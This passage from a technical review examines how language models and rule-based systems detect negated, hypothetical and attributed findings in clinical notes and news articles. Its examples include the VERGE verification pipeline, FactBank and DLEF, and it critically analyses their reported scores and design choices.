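| MIMIC-III radiology reports | 0.950 | 0.691 | 0.977 |

The model handled plain negation well in every kind of note. It had more trouble with findings labeled "possible", though the figure for physician letters rests on only 34 of them. Van Aken and colleagues attributed about 45% of the model's errors to inconsistent labels. Annotators had sometimes marked a phrase such as "consistent with" as present and sometimes as possible. Physicians agree much better on negation. In the NegEx study, pairs of physicians read 200 of the same sentences and disagreed about one finding.

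About 20% of the errors involved a cue some distance from the finding. For example, the model failed to label the rash as absent in "His rash on the right hand was examined further and is now resolved." The model was given the whole sentence, but van Aken and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use only nearby cues. It also missed misspelled cues, such as "probalbe".

In *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models*, Ji, Yu and Wang (2024) used generative models instead, mainly Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Their best overall F1 was 0.89 on i2b2 data and 0.74 on notes about sleep disorders from their own medical centre. One version of Llama 2 that they tuned for the task reached 0.98 on negated findings in the i2b2 data but only 0.14 in the sleep notes. ConText's score also fell, from 0.74 to 0.30.

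The sleep test included just 15 negated findings, so the scores are rough. The tuned and untuned models also have identical scores on four of the six classes in the sleep notes, so either the tuning made no difference there or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table. The drop is still a reason to test a classifier on the kind of notes it will be used on. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* finds no clear evidence that statistical methods beat ConText. That seems too pessimistic for text like the i2b2 summaries, but a hospital with unusual notes and few labelled examples may still be wise to start with rules.

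Ji and colleagues also describe a case that no sentence-level method could solve. A note mentions joint stiffness and, in a later sentence, reports that the patient's earlier symptoms "are no longer present". The model labelled the stiffness as present.

In March 2025, researchers at a company that sells clinical language models reported an accuracy of 0.962 for a large language model they had tuned to classify assertions. GPT-4o scored 0.901 on the same test, so the tuned model made fewer than half as many errors. Its largest gain, 23.4%, was on hypothetical findings. The company has an interest in showing that specialised models beat general ones, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Still, the result suggests that a general model can do well overall but misclassify hypothetical findings, such as the fever in "return if fever develops".

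### Rare classes and overall accuracy

The i2b2 data used by van Aken and colleagues contains 21,064 present findings, 6,144 absent ones and 1,418 possible ones. The conditional, hypothetical and associated-with-someone-else classes together make up 6% of the labels, or about 1,800 findings. A classifier that mislabeled every finding in these three classes and no others would still have an accuracy of 94%, even though it would attribute relatives' diseases to patients.

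Comparing two ways of averaging F1 scores can expose this. A micro-average pools all the findings, so it equals accuracy when each finding gets exactly one label. A macro-average computes F1 separately for each class and gives the classes equal weight. The classifier above would have a micro-average of 0.94 but a macro-average below 0.50, because three of its six class scores would be zero. In *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Riloff and Meystre describe their system for the i2b2 challenge, which had features designed specifically for the rare classes. Its micro-average was 94.17%, but its macro-average was still only 79.76%.

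Later studies often left those classes out. Van Aken and colleagues dropped all three, and Ji and colleagues dropped the conditional class, so their scores don't measure performance on conditional findings such as breathlessness on the stairs. A system can also fail on a rare class and lose little overall accuracy. In Ji and colleagues' i2b2 test, ConText scored zero on possible findings, but these were only 42 of the 588 findings, so the failure could lower its accuracy by no more than about 7 percentage points.

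A random sample is a poor way to test for such failures. Of 500 findings drawn at random from notes like these, only about 30 would come from the three rare classes combined, and perhaps a handful would be conditional. It is better to search the notes for phrases such as "if", "on exertion" and "mother", label enough examples of each class, and report a separate score for each class. Overall accuracy on this targeted sample would be a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary notes, because the sample would contain a much larger share of rare cases.

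### Newer models on patient records

Current language models read single sentences far better than NegEx does, so recent work has moved on to complete patient records. For *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) wrote 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, many of which depend on negation, uncertainty, family history or time. His system, EpiKG, extracts facts from a patient's notes and links them in a graph. It uses 122 rules to give each fact an assertion label, and also records whether the fact belongs to the past, present or future. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model of early 2026, then answers the questions.

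| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.8% |
| Facts and passages, without labels | 50.0% |
| Facts and passages, with labels | 46.2% |
| Labelled facts, selected by type of question | 60.2% |
| All the notes, without a graph | 59.2% |

Adding the labels slightly lowered overall accuracy, though the drop could be due to chance. But on individual question types, the changes were large. Accuracy rose by 22.7 percentage points on questions about negation and by 15.0 on questions about uncertainty, but fell by 30.0 on questions about a patient's history and by 45.0 on questions about the order of events. In one example, the graph still listed a patient's gallstones as present after they had resolved, and the model gave a wrong answer when asked about the patient's past conditions.

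The labels became useful when the program used them to choose which facts to pass to the model. For a question about the patient's current state, for instance, it passed on only facts that still held. Giving the model all the notes worked almost as well overall, and is cheaper for a developer whose records fit into the model's input. However, that approach got only 18.0% of questions about the current state right, compared with 70.0% for the graph system when it was told each question's type in advance.

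These figures are only a rough guide. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords, and for several types of question it ignored whether the answer affirmed or denied them. The program's scores matched a physician's in 54.2% of the cases compared. Stinard built EpiKG, created the test and founded a start-up that is exploring uses of the technology, so his results are not independent of EpiKG, though they are independent of the company that makes Claude. The results also don't show how often Opus 4.6 would assign a finding to the wrong class.

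Stinard, a physician, audited the test's automatically generated reference answers and found that 56% of those he checked were defective. The main cause was a systematic error in the rules, which treated "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition. Doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has. A benchmark built on such assertion labels penalises a model for interpreting the note correctly, and a training reward built on them would teach the model the same mistake.

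Programs that write notes can lose the assertion status as well. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* examines how clinicians corrected notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations with patients. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to", and in one note they replaced a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease, with a suspected drug reaction. An extractor reading an uncorrected draft would find the diagnosis stated as fact. The source span would be genuine and support the extracted value, so checking the value against the note alone could not catch the error.

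### Assertion status as a field in the schema

If a schema has a single list called "findings", the line about bleeding, fever and colon cancer yields three values, and all of them pass a presence check. The list does not tell a later program that the patient may have none of the three. A better schema stores the status and the experiencer beside each finding:

| Finding | Status | Experiencer | Source span |
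|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal bleeding | Absent | Patient | "denies rectal bleeding" |
| Fever | Hypothetical | Patient | "return if fever develops" |
| Colon cancer | Present | Mother | "mother had colon cancer" |

A program can list the patient's own diagnoses by selecting the findings whose status is "present" and whose experiencer is "patient". It can fill a family-history field from the same records. It can also use a record of denied bleeding as evidence for a "no".

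The extra columns also let a support check test the full finding against the source span. From the value "rectal bleeding" alone, a program can form only the statement "The patient has rectal bleeding", which the span contradicts. From the complete row, it can form "The patient denies rectal bleeding", which the span entails. If the extractor had wrongly recorded the bleeding as present, the check would reject the row.

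Status and experiencer need separate columns. The i2b2 scheme allows only one label per finding, so "Her mother had colon cancer" and "Her mother never had colon cancer" both get the "someone else" label, which doesn't record whether the mother had cancer. ConText avoids this by giving each finding three properties. In VERGE, Hooman and colleagues also record assertion status and experiencer separately for each claim sent to the verifier.

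A doctor's uncertainty is also different from the extractor's. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, a labelling scheme for conditions common in old age, has a "suspected" tag for conditions the note's writer suspects and a separate "low confidence" tag for annotators who are unsure of their own reading. If a schema offers only a confidence score, a model might give a low score to a diagnosis that the doctor clearly described as suspected. A reviewer could not then tell whether to reread the note or wait for the test results.

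Common health data standards cannot always record whether a finding was negated, hypothetical or conditional. According to Stinard, OMOP, a shared format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of its main table of conditions. FHIR, a standard for exchanging records, has a field for whether a diagnosis is confirmed, but only for conditions. A hospital that converts its extracted data to one of these formats may therefore need to store that status separately.

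The schema should also have a value for notes that leave it unclear whether a finding is present. *PrecLLM*, a system that extracts patient characteristics with small language models, classifies each note as "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", with "Unknown" covering cases such as a pending test result. Without this third option, a model would have to record an unresolved finding as present or absent.

A negative finding is harder to check when the topic never came up in the conversation. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that checks clinical notes against the conversation between doctor and patient. A claim that something is absent counts as supported only if the doctor or patient explicitly denied it, while an entry such as "Not documented" always passes. The rule is sensible, but one of the prompt's two examples of an explicit denial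 is "no prior surgeries mentioned", which could also describe a conversation in which nobody brought up surgery. A model that followed this example could accept "no prior surgeries" when nobody had asked the patient.

The status also needs a date if the program combines several notes. PrecLLM takes a majority vote among a patient's notes and ignores the ones marked "Unknown". Suppose three notes record a disease as absent, and a fourth, written after a positive test, records it as confirmed. The vote is three to one for "No", although each note was labelled correctly and the patient has the disease.

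## Checking colorectal symptoms against the whole clinical note

A single note can also contradict itself. Many American notes include a review of systems, a checklist of symptoms by part of the body, which doctors often fill with denials from a template. The same note may open with the patient's account of bleeding and later list bleeding as denied. Hooman and colleagues designed VERGE with such notes in mind. It looks for six symptoms that can point to colorectal cancer (abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain, diarrhea, constipation and weight loss) and for a family history of the disease. The patients were all under 50, an age at which doctors usually order tests because of symptoms rather than for routine screening.

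The notes come from Parkland Health, a public health system in Dallas, and date from 2010 to 2020. One clinician read them and marked each finding as present or not, which produced 4,033 labelled note-finding pairs from 578 notes. The finding was present in 702 pairs (17.4%).

### Overruling a templated denial

The first of VERGE's four agents to run is the extractor, a small language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) that answers yes or no for all seven findings at once. With each answer it returns a quotation, its section in the note, the assertion status and the experiencer. Its prompt contains the note, up to two passages per finding from the medical literature, and a precedence rule that Hooman and colleagues worked out with a Parkland physician. Under this rule, the narrative parts of the note, such as the reason for the visit and the history, override a conflicting denial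 in the review of systems.

Two studies give good reason to distrust the checklist. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) recorded nine emergency trainees with 180 patients and compared the recordings with the notes. The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems the trainees had documented as reviewed. In 54.8% of the records, the trainee had used a blanket statement that all other systems were negative. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) found that nearly half of 49 primary care notes contained information they could not verify in the transcript, and they name templates as a likely contributor.

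But a denial that nobody checked can still be true. Most patients don't have most symptoms, so a template that denies everything will usually be right by luck. This invented note shows how that complicates the rule:

> **Reason for visit:** Blood in stool.
>
> **History:** Bright red blood on the toilet paper for two weeks. Stools are hard and she strains to pass them. Cramping pain in the lower abdomen on most days last week, now gone.
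>
> **Review of systems:** Negative for abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain and weight loss.

| Finding | History | Review of systems | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal bleeding | Affirms it | Denies it | Yes |
| Weight loss | Does not mention it | Denies it | No |
| Rectal pain | Mentions straining, but no pain | Denies it | No |
| Abdominal pain | Describes pain that has gone | Denies it | Depends on the field |

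The rule is easy to apply to the bleeding. Rectal pain is harder because the model must first determine whether the history and the checklist disagree. They don't, because people can strain without pain. But a model that has just read that denials are unreliable may treat the straining as evidence of pain and answer yes.

Hooman and colleagues found that adding the rule to a prompt containing only the note and the instructions raised recall from 0.715 to 0.755 but lowered precision from 0.706 to 0.625. With 702 findings to detect, that works out at about 28 more true findings and 109 more false ones. The rule was still better than guessing, because about 20% of the net additional "yes" answers were correct, while only about 6% of the pairs answered "no" under the plain prompt were really positive. The paper doesn't report which mistakes lowered precision, but misreadings like the one about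 straining are a plausible cause. In the finished extractor, which kept the rule, only 47% of the "yes" answers on rectal pain were correct.

The finished extractor had a precision of 0.764 and a recall of 0.705. Its recall was slightly lower than the plain prompt's, so the later changes, mainly the passages from the literature, had cancelled out the rule's benefit to recall. Nobody reported testing the finished extractor without the rule, which makes it hard to say whether the rule was still worth having.

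A narrower rule might have fewer drawbacks. Berdahl and colleagues also checked the physical examinations in their notes. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region and 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. If doctors ask questions in the same selective way, a denial of bowel symptoms deserves more trust when the patient came about her bowels than when she came about a cough.

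The right balance may also have shifted since 2020. *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that US billing rules stopped requiring a review of systems for office visits in 2021 and in all settings in 2023, and that doctors then said they spent less effort on it. Newer notes may contain fewer templated denials, and a larger share of those that remain may reflect questions the patient was actually asked.

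*Validation of a Natural Language Processing Algorithm for Detecting Infectious Disease Symptoms* (Hardjojo, Gunachandran and colleagues, 2018) describes a Singaporean system for monitoring infectious diseases in which any affirmed mention of a symptom overrides a denial elsewhere in the same record. This goes further than VERGE's rule because it ignores which section each statement is in, but it suits a health agency that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an outbreak.

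In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025) used a guideline for brain scan reports that gave the radiologist's concluding "Impression" precedence over the more detailed "Findings". On 100 consecutive reports, including the guideline in the prompt raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.83 to 0.95 and barely changed recall. The guideline contained about a dozen instructions, so the precedence rule can explain only part of the gain. The result does suggest that such a rule need not reduce recall much when the document has a section for stating the conclusion.

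Section rules also depend on reports being divided into sections consistently. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked with cancer researchers who trusted the diagnostic section of a pathology report more than the clinical history in the same report. They instructed the model to use only the diagnostic section, with imperfect results. One of the researchers had warned that some reports might not be structured that way.

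### Grounding and clinical validity

The extractor's answers go to the claim composer, which turns them into seven fixed-format records. The composer has no access to the note, so it cannot add evidence, and it does not change labels.

The verifier then checks each "yes" in two ways. It first checks textual grounding, meaning whether the quotation comes from the note. It tries an exact match, then a match that ignores differences in case and spacing, then a search for a run of at least four matching tokens (words or pieces of words). It also calculates several scores for overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. From these results, it rates the grounding as strong, moderate, weak or none.

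A language model judges clinical validity separately. It uses the full note to assess whether the quoted passage asserts the finding, concerns the patient rather than a relative, has the right timing, and directly supports this particular finding. A "yes" passes only if its grounding is strong or moderate and the model accepts it.

Suppose the extractor answers "yes" for weight loss in the invented note and quotes "weight loss" from the checklist. The grounding is strong because the quote matches the note exactly. SafePassage's scorer would receive only those two words, but VERGE's judge also receives the "Negative for" at the start of the line and can reject the answer. Checking against the whole note is practical here because the notes are short, with a median of 383 tokens.

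A rejected claim goes to the refiner with the reasons for the rejection. The refiner rereads the note and proposes a new label. If it proposes "yes", it must supply a quotation that matches the note exactly or almost exactly; otherwise the program changes the answer to "no". If it proposes "no", it must explain why the earlier evidence failed. The verifier can then check the new claim and send it back, for up to five rounds.

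### Fewer false findings, about as many true ones

The last two columns of this table give approximate counts, calculated from the published precision and recall and the 702 positive pairs.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-only prompt | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 502 | 209 |
| The same prompt with the precedence rule | 0.625 | 0.755 | 0.684 | 530 | 318 |
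| Finished extractor | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.733 | 495 | 153 |
| ConText | 0.846 | 0.613 | 0.711 | 430 | 78 |
| VERGE | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.769 | 493 | 88 |

Compared with the extractor alone, VERGE removed about 65 false findings and lost about two true ones. Hooman and colleagues resampled the patients to see how much chance could have affected the result. The 95% interval for the gain in precision ran from 5.7 to 11.2 percentage points, and the interval for the change in recall included zero. When they replaced Llama with Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, F1 was almost the same, at 0.767.

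The ConText baseline, which applies cue-and-scope rules to a list of medical terms, nearly matched VERGE's precision without a language model, but it identified about 63 fewer true findings. It is a reasonable choice only for a clinic that is more concerned about false alarms than missed symptoms.

The improvement was also uneven across findings. VERGE changed 133 labels, 98 of them correctly and 35 incorrectly. Rectal pain accounted for 43 of the correct changes, and precision on that symptom rose from 0.47 to 0.65. On diarrhea, constipation and weight loss, VERGE corrected 7 labels but made 15 correct ones wrong. The extractor's precision on those three was already between 0.89 and 0.94, so the verifier had few false findings to catch and many correct ones it could wrongly change. A developer should therefore measure each field separately, and may want to turn off automatic correction where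 the extractor already does well.

All these scores are based on one clinician's labels, which may contain errors. In the stroke study, two annotators disagreed on 80 of 2,000 labels, and Wihl and colleagues attributed 54 of the disagreements to carelessness. If each annotator made half of those errors, an equally careful clinician would get about 54 of VERGE's 4,033 labels wrong, compared with VERGE's net gain of 63 labels over the extractor. Wrong labels affect both systems' scores, so they wouldn't necessarily eliminate the gain, but they do make the results for single findings less reliable. The family history result is the least reliable because it has only 18 positive cases.

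### What was wrong with the flagged claims

The verifier flagged 367 of the 4,033 claims, or 9.1%, in its first pass. One claim could have several problems:

| Problem | Claims |
|---|---|
| Failure of clinical validity | 222 |
| Weak grounding | 46 |
| No evidence supplied | 13 |
| Evidence not found in the note | 8 |
| A "no" despite apparent evidence for "yes" | 189 |

Validity failures outnumbered all grounding problems combined by more than three to one. A program that checked only whether the quotation was present would have missed most of the validity failures.

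The 222 includes negated and hypothetical symptoms, but also findings that belong to a relative, problems that are out of date, and quotations about something else. Hooman and colleagues don't break it down by negation, but they name genuine text cited for the wrong finding as the dominant error. In their example, the extractor reported abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The judge rejected the claim because the passage described bleeding, not abdominal pain. A test for negation would have missed this error, since the quotation was accurate and the passage affirmed the bleeding.

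The flags are also judgments by a small model, and only 98 labels were corrected. Some of the other flags were probably false alarms. Others may have correctly marked a bad quotation for a correct label, since an extractor can quote the wrong sentence from a note that supports its answer elsewhere.

### Searching for evidence against a "no"

An extractor that answers "no" often has nothing to quote, so the verifier searches the note for the symptom's names and synonyms, looking for any passage that affirms the patient has the symptom now. It disregards denials, resolved entries in the problem list, and passages that name the symptom without confirming it. If it still finds an affirming passage, it sends the "no" to the refiner.

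This is a more promising design than asking a model whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They gave LLM judges pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 79% to 94% when the flawed note had an added or altered fact but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. VERGE has an easier task because the seven findings to look for are specified in advance.

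Even so, the search did not raise recall. The extractor had missed about 207 true findings, and VERGE still missed about 209 after all the corrections. The verifier flagged 189 "no" answers, enough that accurate flags could have raised recall substantially. But most flagged claims of all kinds kept their original label, so many of these flags were probably false alarms. The search also depends on its list of synonyms. If "blood on the toilet paper" isn't on the list, it cannot trigger a second look at a "no" for rectal bleeding.

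Hooman and colleagues also tried using the extractor's uncertainty, measured from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They flagged 571 uncertain "no" answers, of which 53 were wrong. A targeted review recovered 5 of the 53 but added 35 false findings, which lowered precision from 0.849 to 0.802. They conclude that uncertainty is better for choosing claims for a second review than for correcting them automatically.

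### Five rounds, then a person

Most of the 367 flagged claims settled within five rounds, 80 with a new label and 226 with the old one. Another 59 were still switching between "yes" and "no" after the fifth round, and two hit a technical error. Those 61 claims, 1.5% of all claims checked, went to a person.

Reviewing 61 claims is a small amount of work, but the low count is little evidence that the other 98.5% are reliable. VERGE's final labels contain about 297 errors (88 false findings and 209 missed ones). Even if all 61 claims were wrong and the reviewer fixed every one, about four-fifths of the errors would remain. The program sends a claim to the reviewer when the verifier and refiner cannot agree on an answer, but two agents running on the same model can easily agree on a wrong one.

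*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which extracts data from reports of prostate cancer trials, sends far more values to human reviewers. Two agents read each report in different ways, and a reviewer sees the values on which they disagree, along with any that a verifier could not reproduce. These made up 15.6% of the values and contained 40% of the errors. If the reviewer caught and corrected all of those errors, accuracy would rise from 91.70% to 95.22%. Disagreement between agents that work differently seems a better reason for human review than one model's failure to settle on an answer, although it means reviewing ten times as large a share of the output.

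The five-round limit may also have affected VERGE's scores. A claim that runs out of rounds keeps its latest label, and the published results include it. Of VERGE's 133 label changes, only 80 belong to claims that settled, so the other 53 or so must be among the 61 claims that went to a person. An odd limit would produce this pattern, because a label that flips every round is reversed after five rounds but back to the original after four or six. Nobody knows how many of those 53 changes were correct, so it would be worth scoring the unsettled claims separately.

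The descriptions of the loop also conflict on whether the verifier rechecks every correction. According to one passage it does, but according to another, a claim leaves the loop as soon as the refiner keeps its label. If the second is right, the refiner could replace a bad quotation with another bad one that the verifier would never check. This could affect any of the 226 claims that kept their labels.

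When the refiner cannot find a matching quotation for a "yes", it also defaults to "no", as if a failed search were evidence that the patient lacks the symptom. In their review of missed findings, Hooman and colleagues saw cases where the verifier had rightly rejected a quotation and the refiner recorded "no" without looking for a better one. EviSearch's developers tested a similar policy of dropping any value that the verifier could not reproduce, and 53% of the values dropped for that reason were correct. In the version they kept, such a value stays in the table with a warning. The system can answer "not reported" only if it also lists the pages it read and what they contain.

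### Symptoms that resolve before the end of the note

Another pattern in the same review of missed findings was a symptom described early in a note and later reported as resolved, like the cramping pain in the invented note. The precedence rule cannot help because both statements are in the narrative.

In these cases the clinician had marked the symptom as present and VERGE had output "no". Part of the disagreement may be over what the field means. The clinician's label records whether the note documents the finding as present, while VERGE's search for missed evidence accepts only a symptom that the patient has now. Pain that ended last week would count under the first definition but not the second. The stroke guideline excludes earlier findings that are no longer present, which makes sense for a scan meant to show the current state of the brain. For cancer symptoms, it may be safer to include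 earlier findings, since bleeding that stopped last week can still be a reason to order a test. A schema could avoid the problem by using separate fields for symptoms during the current illness and symptoms on the day of the visit.

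## Reported and denied events in news articles

A news article can quote several people who contradict each other, and the journalist often takes no side, whereas a clinical note usually has one author who decides how much of the patient's account to accept. Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Triples*, had experts mark the claims that 24 articles about the war in Ukraine attributed to a person or organisation. They found 367, about 15 per article. Half were direct quotations, 28% mixed quoted words with paraphrase, and 22% were pure paraphrase, with no quotation marks to show where the claim begins. An extractor that fills in a field such as "towns captured" from one of these articles can copy a town's name exactly and still record one army's claim as fact.

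### Certainty, polarity and source

FactBank, which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, is a standard corpus in linguistics for this problem. Its annotators marked the events in news text, usually verbs or nouns such as "acquisition". Each label gives the event's certainty (certain, probable or possible), its polarity (whether it happened or did not) and its source (the person or organisation whose view the label describes). If the source takes no position, the event is labelled "unknown".

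Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the scheme with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." It contains two events, and one of them needs two labels:

| Event | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Said | The author | True |
| Phasing out | The author | Unknown |
| Phasing out | Trurit Inc., as the author reports it | True |

"Unknown" means that the author confirms the company made the statement but doesn't commit to whether it is true. It doesn't imply that the author doubts the company. The labels suit a grounding check because they describe how people present an event, not whether it took place, so they would be the same if Trurit were lying.

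Suppose a schema has a field for products that Trurit is discontinuing, and an extractor returns "legacy routers". The value passes a presence check. Strictly, it should fail a support check, because the sentence does not entail that Trurit is phasing out anything. But a company normally knows its own plans, and many users would accept its word. The schema's designer has to decide whether to accept such claims, and a program can apply that decision only if the record shows who made the claim. The clinical class "associated with someone else" doesn't provide this information, because it records who has a disease rather than who asserts it.

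The reporting verb can change the author's label. Like "pointed out", the verb "know" commits the author to the truth of the reported event, even when the verb is negated. A journalist who writes "Investors do not know that the factory has closed" presents the closure as a fact, so a filter that treated "not" as a denial of the closure would be wrong.

Models can misjudge claims that follow such verbs. *From Factuality to Meta-Factivity* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 ten times on a claim about economic development that followed the words "Everyone knows that". The model called the claim uncertain nine times, although the expected answer was "factual". When the text also included a clause in which an official pointed out that other things mattered more, the model answered "factual" all ten times. The test used a single claim in four wordings, so it shows that an irrelevant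 clause can change a model's answer, but not how often that happens.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. Liu, Xia and colleagues hold that "The doctor did not deny that the medicine caused the side effect" presents the side effect as a fact. The sentence would also be true if the doctor had refused to comment, so "unknown" seems the safer label for an extractor.

### Scores for authors and quoted sources

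Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on 280 FactBank sentences with 1,326 labels. The prompt explained the scheme but gave no worked examples. In one version of the test, the language model did all the work. In the other, a small tuned model marked the events first, and the language model supplied only the sources and labels. Every model did better in the second version, and these are some of its F1 scores:

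| Model | Author's labels | Quoted sources' labels |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 66.0 | 19.9 |

The author scores understate labelling accuracy, because an answer counted only if the event, source and label all matched FactBank's, and the model that marked the events had an F1 of only 89.0. If that model's mistakes carried straight through to the final score, o1 gave the right label to nearly nine in ten of the correctly marked events.

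The scores for quoted sources are much harder to interpret. FactBank reduces each source to one word, so Trurit Inc. becomes "Inc.", and a model that answered "Trurit" would get no credit. Murzaku and Rambow therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the models' source names in FactBank's style before scoring them. Naming differences alone lowered DeepSeek R1's score by almost ten points. It scored 17.5 without the rewriting, 25.3 with it, and 27.1 when GPT-4o could see the correct name and only had to decide whether the two names referred to the same source.

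The remaining errors in DeepSeek R1's answers include 123 wrong sources and 77 missed events. The paper's text also lists 73 events that FactBank does not recognise and 53 events with the wrong label, but its table swaps these two counts. Wrong labels therefore make up only 16% or 22% of the 326 errors. Many of the wrong labels concern events that had not happened yet. In "Mary offered to buy an apple", for example, FactBank labels the buying "unknown", but models tended to answer "true" or "probable".

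Wrong sources matter more for extraction than missed events, because an extractor's schema already specifies what to look for. According to the paper's text, the most common mistake was naming the author instead of the quoted source, which makes a quoted claim look like a fact. But the table lists 50 cases under a heading that implies the opposite, with the author as the right answer. The results therefore don't establish how often the model attributed someone else's claim to the journalist, and the score of 25.3 doesn't show that it did so three times out of four.

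### Evidence from newer models

All seven models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. Two studies from 2026 give indirect evidence.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much models discount a claim when it is attributed to someone else. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a hypothesis about it, then estimated it again after reading one more sentence. The prompt introduced that sentence either as something the reader had learned or with the words "Someone said that". The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across 15 configurations of models and access methods, the extra sentence moved the estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement in 13 of them, but only by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

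Newer models therefore respond to attribution, but they still give anonymous hearsay much of the weight of a stated fact. That may be sensible, since most of what people say about everyday scenes is true, and Jhang provides no human baseline for how much attribution should shift their output. A support check, however, has to establish whether the author vouches for the value, and a model that relies only on how likely the value is will tend to accept quoted claims. The prompt should therefore include an explicit question about who is making the claim.

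The opposite mistake is to treat an accurate report of a false claim as an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this mistake produced a false result in Rodrigues's own research. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and he gave one of them the wrong destination. A judge model compared each agent's messages with six facts about the trip and flagged every incompatible statement. When the agents could read each other's messages, the share of flagged facts rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading.

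If an agent wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task required Barcelona, it had noticed the error rather than adopted it. Rodrigues had three models from different companies label the messages again, separating values an agent asserted from values it attributed to someone else. When he counted every wrong value the agents mentioned, sharing messages still raised the rate by 20 percentage points. When he counted only the values they asserted, the rate fell by 2 points, which could be chance. Of 50 messages from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

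No human has checked these labels yet. In some later trials, Rodrigues found a small increase in asserted errors. The agents were also instructed to point out discrepancies, which probably made attribution in their messages unusually clear. Still, the three judges agreed fairly well once they could choose "attributed" as an answer. A developer can add that option to a support check with almost no effort.

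### Five mentions of one trade deal

FactBank labels single mentions of an event, but a schema field usually needs one answer for the whole article. *Document-Level Event Factuality Identification via Adversarial Neural Network* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces DLEF, a corpus of 1,727 English and 4,649 Chinese news articles, to study how the status of single mentions relates to that of the event in the whole article. Two annotators labelled both for a chosen event in each article.

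Their main example is an article from November 2017 about a possible trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. The word "reach" occurs five times in connection with the agreement:

| Mention | Who makes the claim | Claim about an agreement | DLEF label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politico.com | The US will reach one before December 2017 | Affirmed |
| 2 | Ildefonso Guajardo, Mexico's economy minister | Mexico has no plan to reach one | Denied |
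| 3 | Guajardo, two days earlier | The two sides may reach one within hours | Possible |
| 4 | Two other Mexican officials | The government has not heard that there will be one | Denied |
| 5 | Some media | The two sides may reach one | Possible |

The annotators labelled the event as denied in the article as a whole, but a program that used the first mention would return "affirmed", and one that used the last would return "possible". A majority vote across the mentions would end in a tie between "denied" and "possible".

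The tie depends on a doubtful label. In mention 4, the officials say only that nobody has informed the government of an agreement, which is weaker than a denial. If the annotators had labelled this mention "unknown", "possible" would have won the vote. A vote also gives the same weight to a minister involved in the talks as to unnamed media guessing about them.

The last-mention rule also fails because the journalist reports Guajardo's denial before the more optimistic statement he had made two days earlier. A program that assumed the statements were in chronological order would conclude that the minister had denied the agreement and then softened his position. Sorting by date would put these two statements in the right order, but most of the others have no date. Journalists also don't normally say that one statement replaces another, as the parties to a contract do when they amend a clause.

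Letting any denial override reports of the event would give the right answer here, but it would fail on an article about a company that denied merger rumours in spring and signed the merger in autumn. The rule makes sense only for a field where a false "yes" does much more harm than a false "no".

All these rules also miss relevant evidence because they use only sentences that name the event. After the fifth mention, the journalist adds that the negotiations now seem likely to continue. This is the article's clearest statement of the journalist's own view, but it doesn't contain the word "reach", so it isn't labeled and none of the rules count it.

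An extractor can miss a denial in the same way. In one of DLEF's Chinese articles, a journalist reports suspicions that the Mexican government had given certain bidders an advantage. In the next sentence, Mexico's foreign ministry denies the rumour without repeating it. The first sentence is labelled "possible", but the event as a whole is denied. If an extractor quoted only the first sentence, a support check would also need at least the next one.

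### Conflict as a warning sign

Articles with conflicting mentions are common in DLEF. In this table, an article counts as conflicting if its mentions of the event have at least two different labels:

| Event in the article as a whole | English articles | Conflicting | Chinese articles | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 1,150 | 11.13% | 2,403 | 14.23% |
| Denied | 279 | 41.94% | 1,342 | 63.41% |
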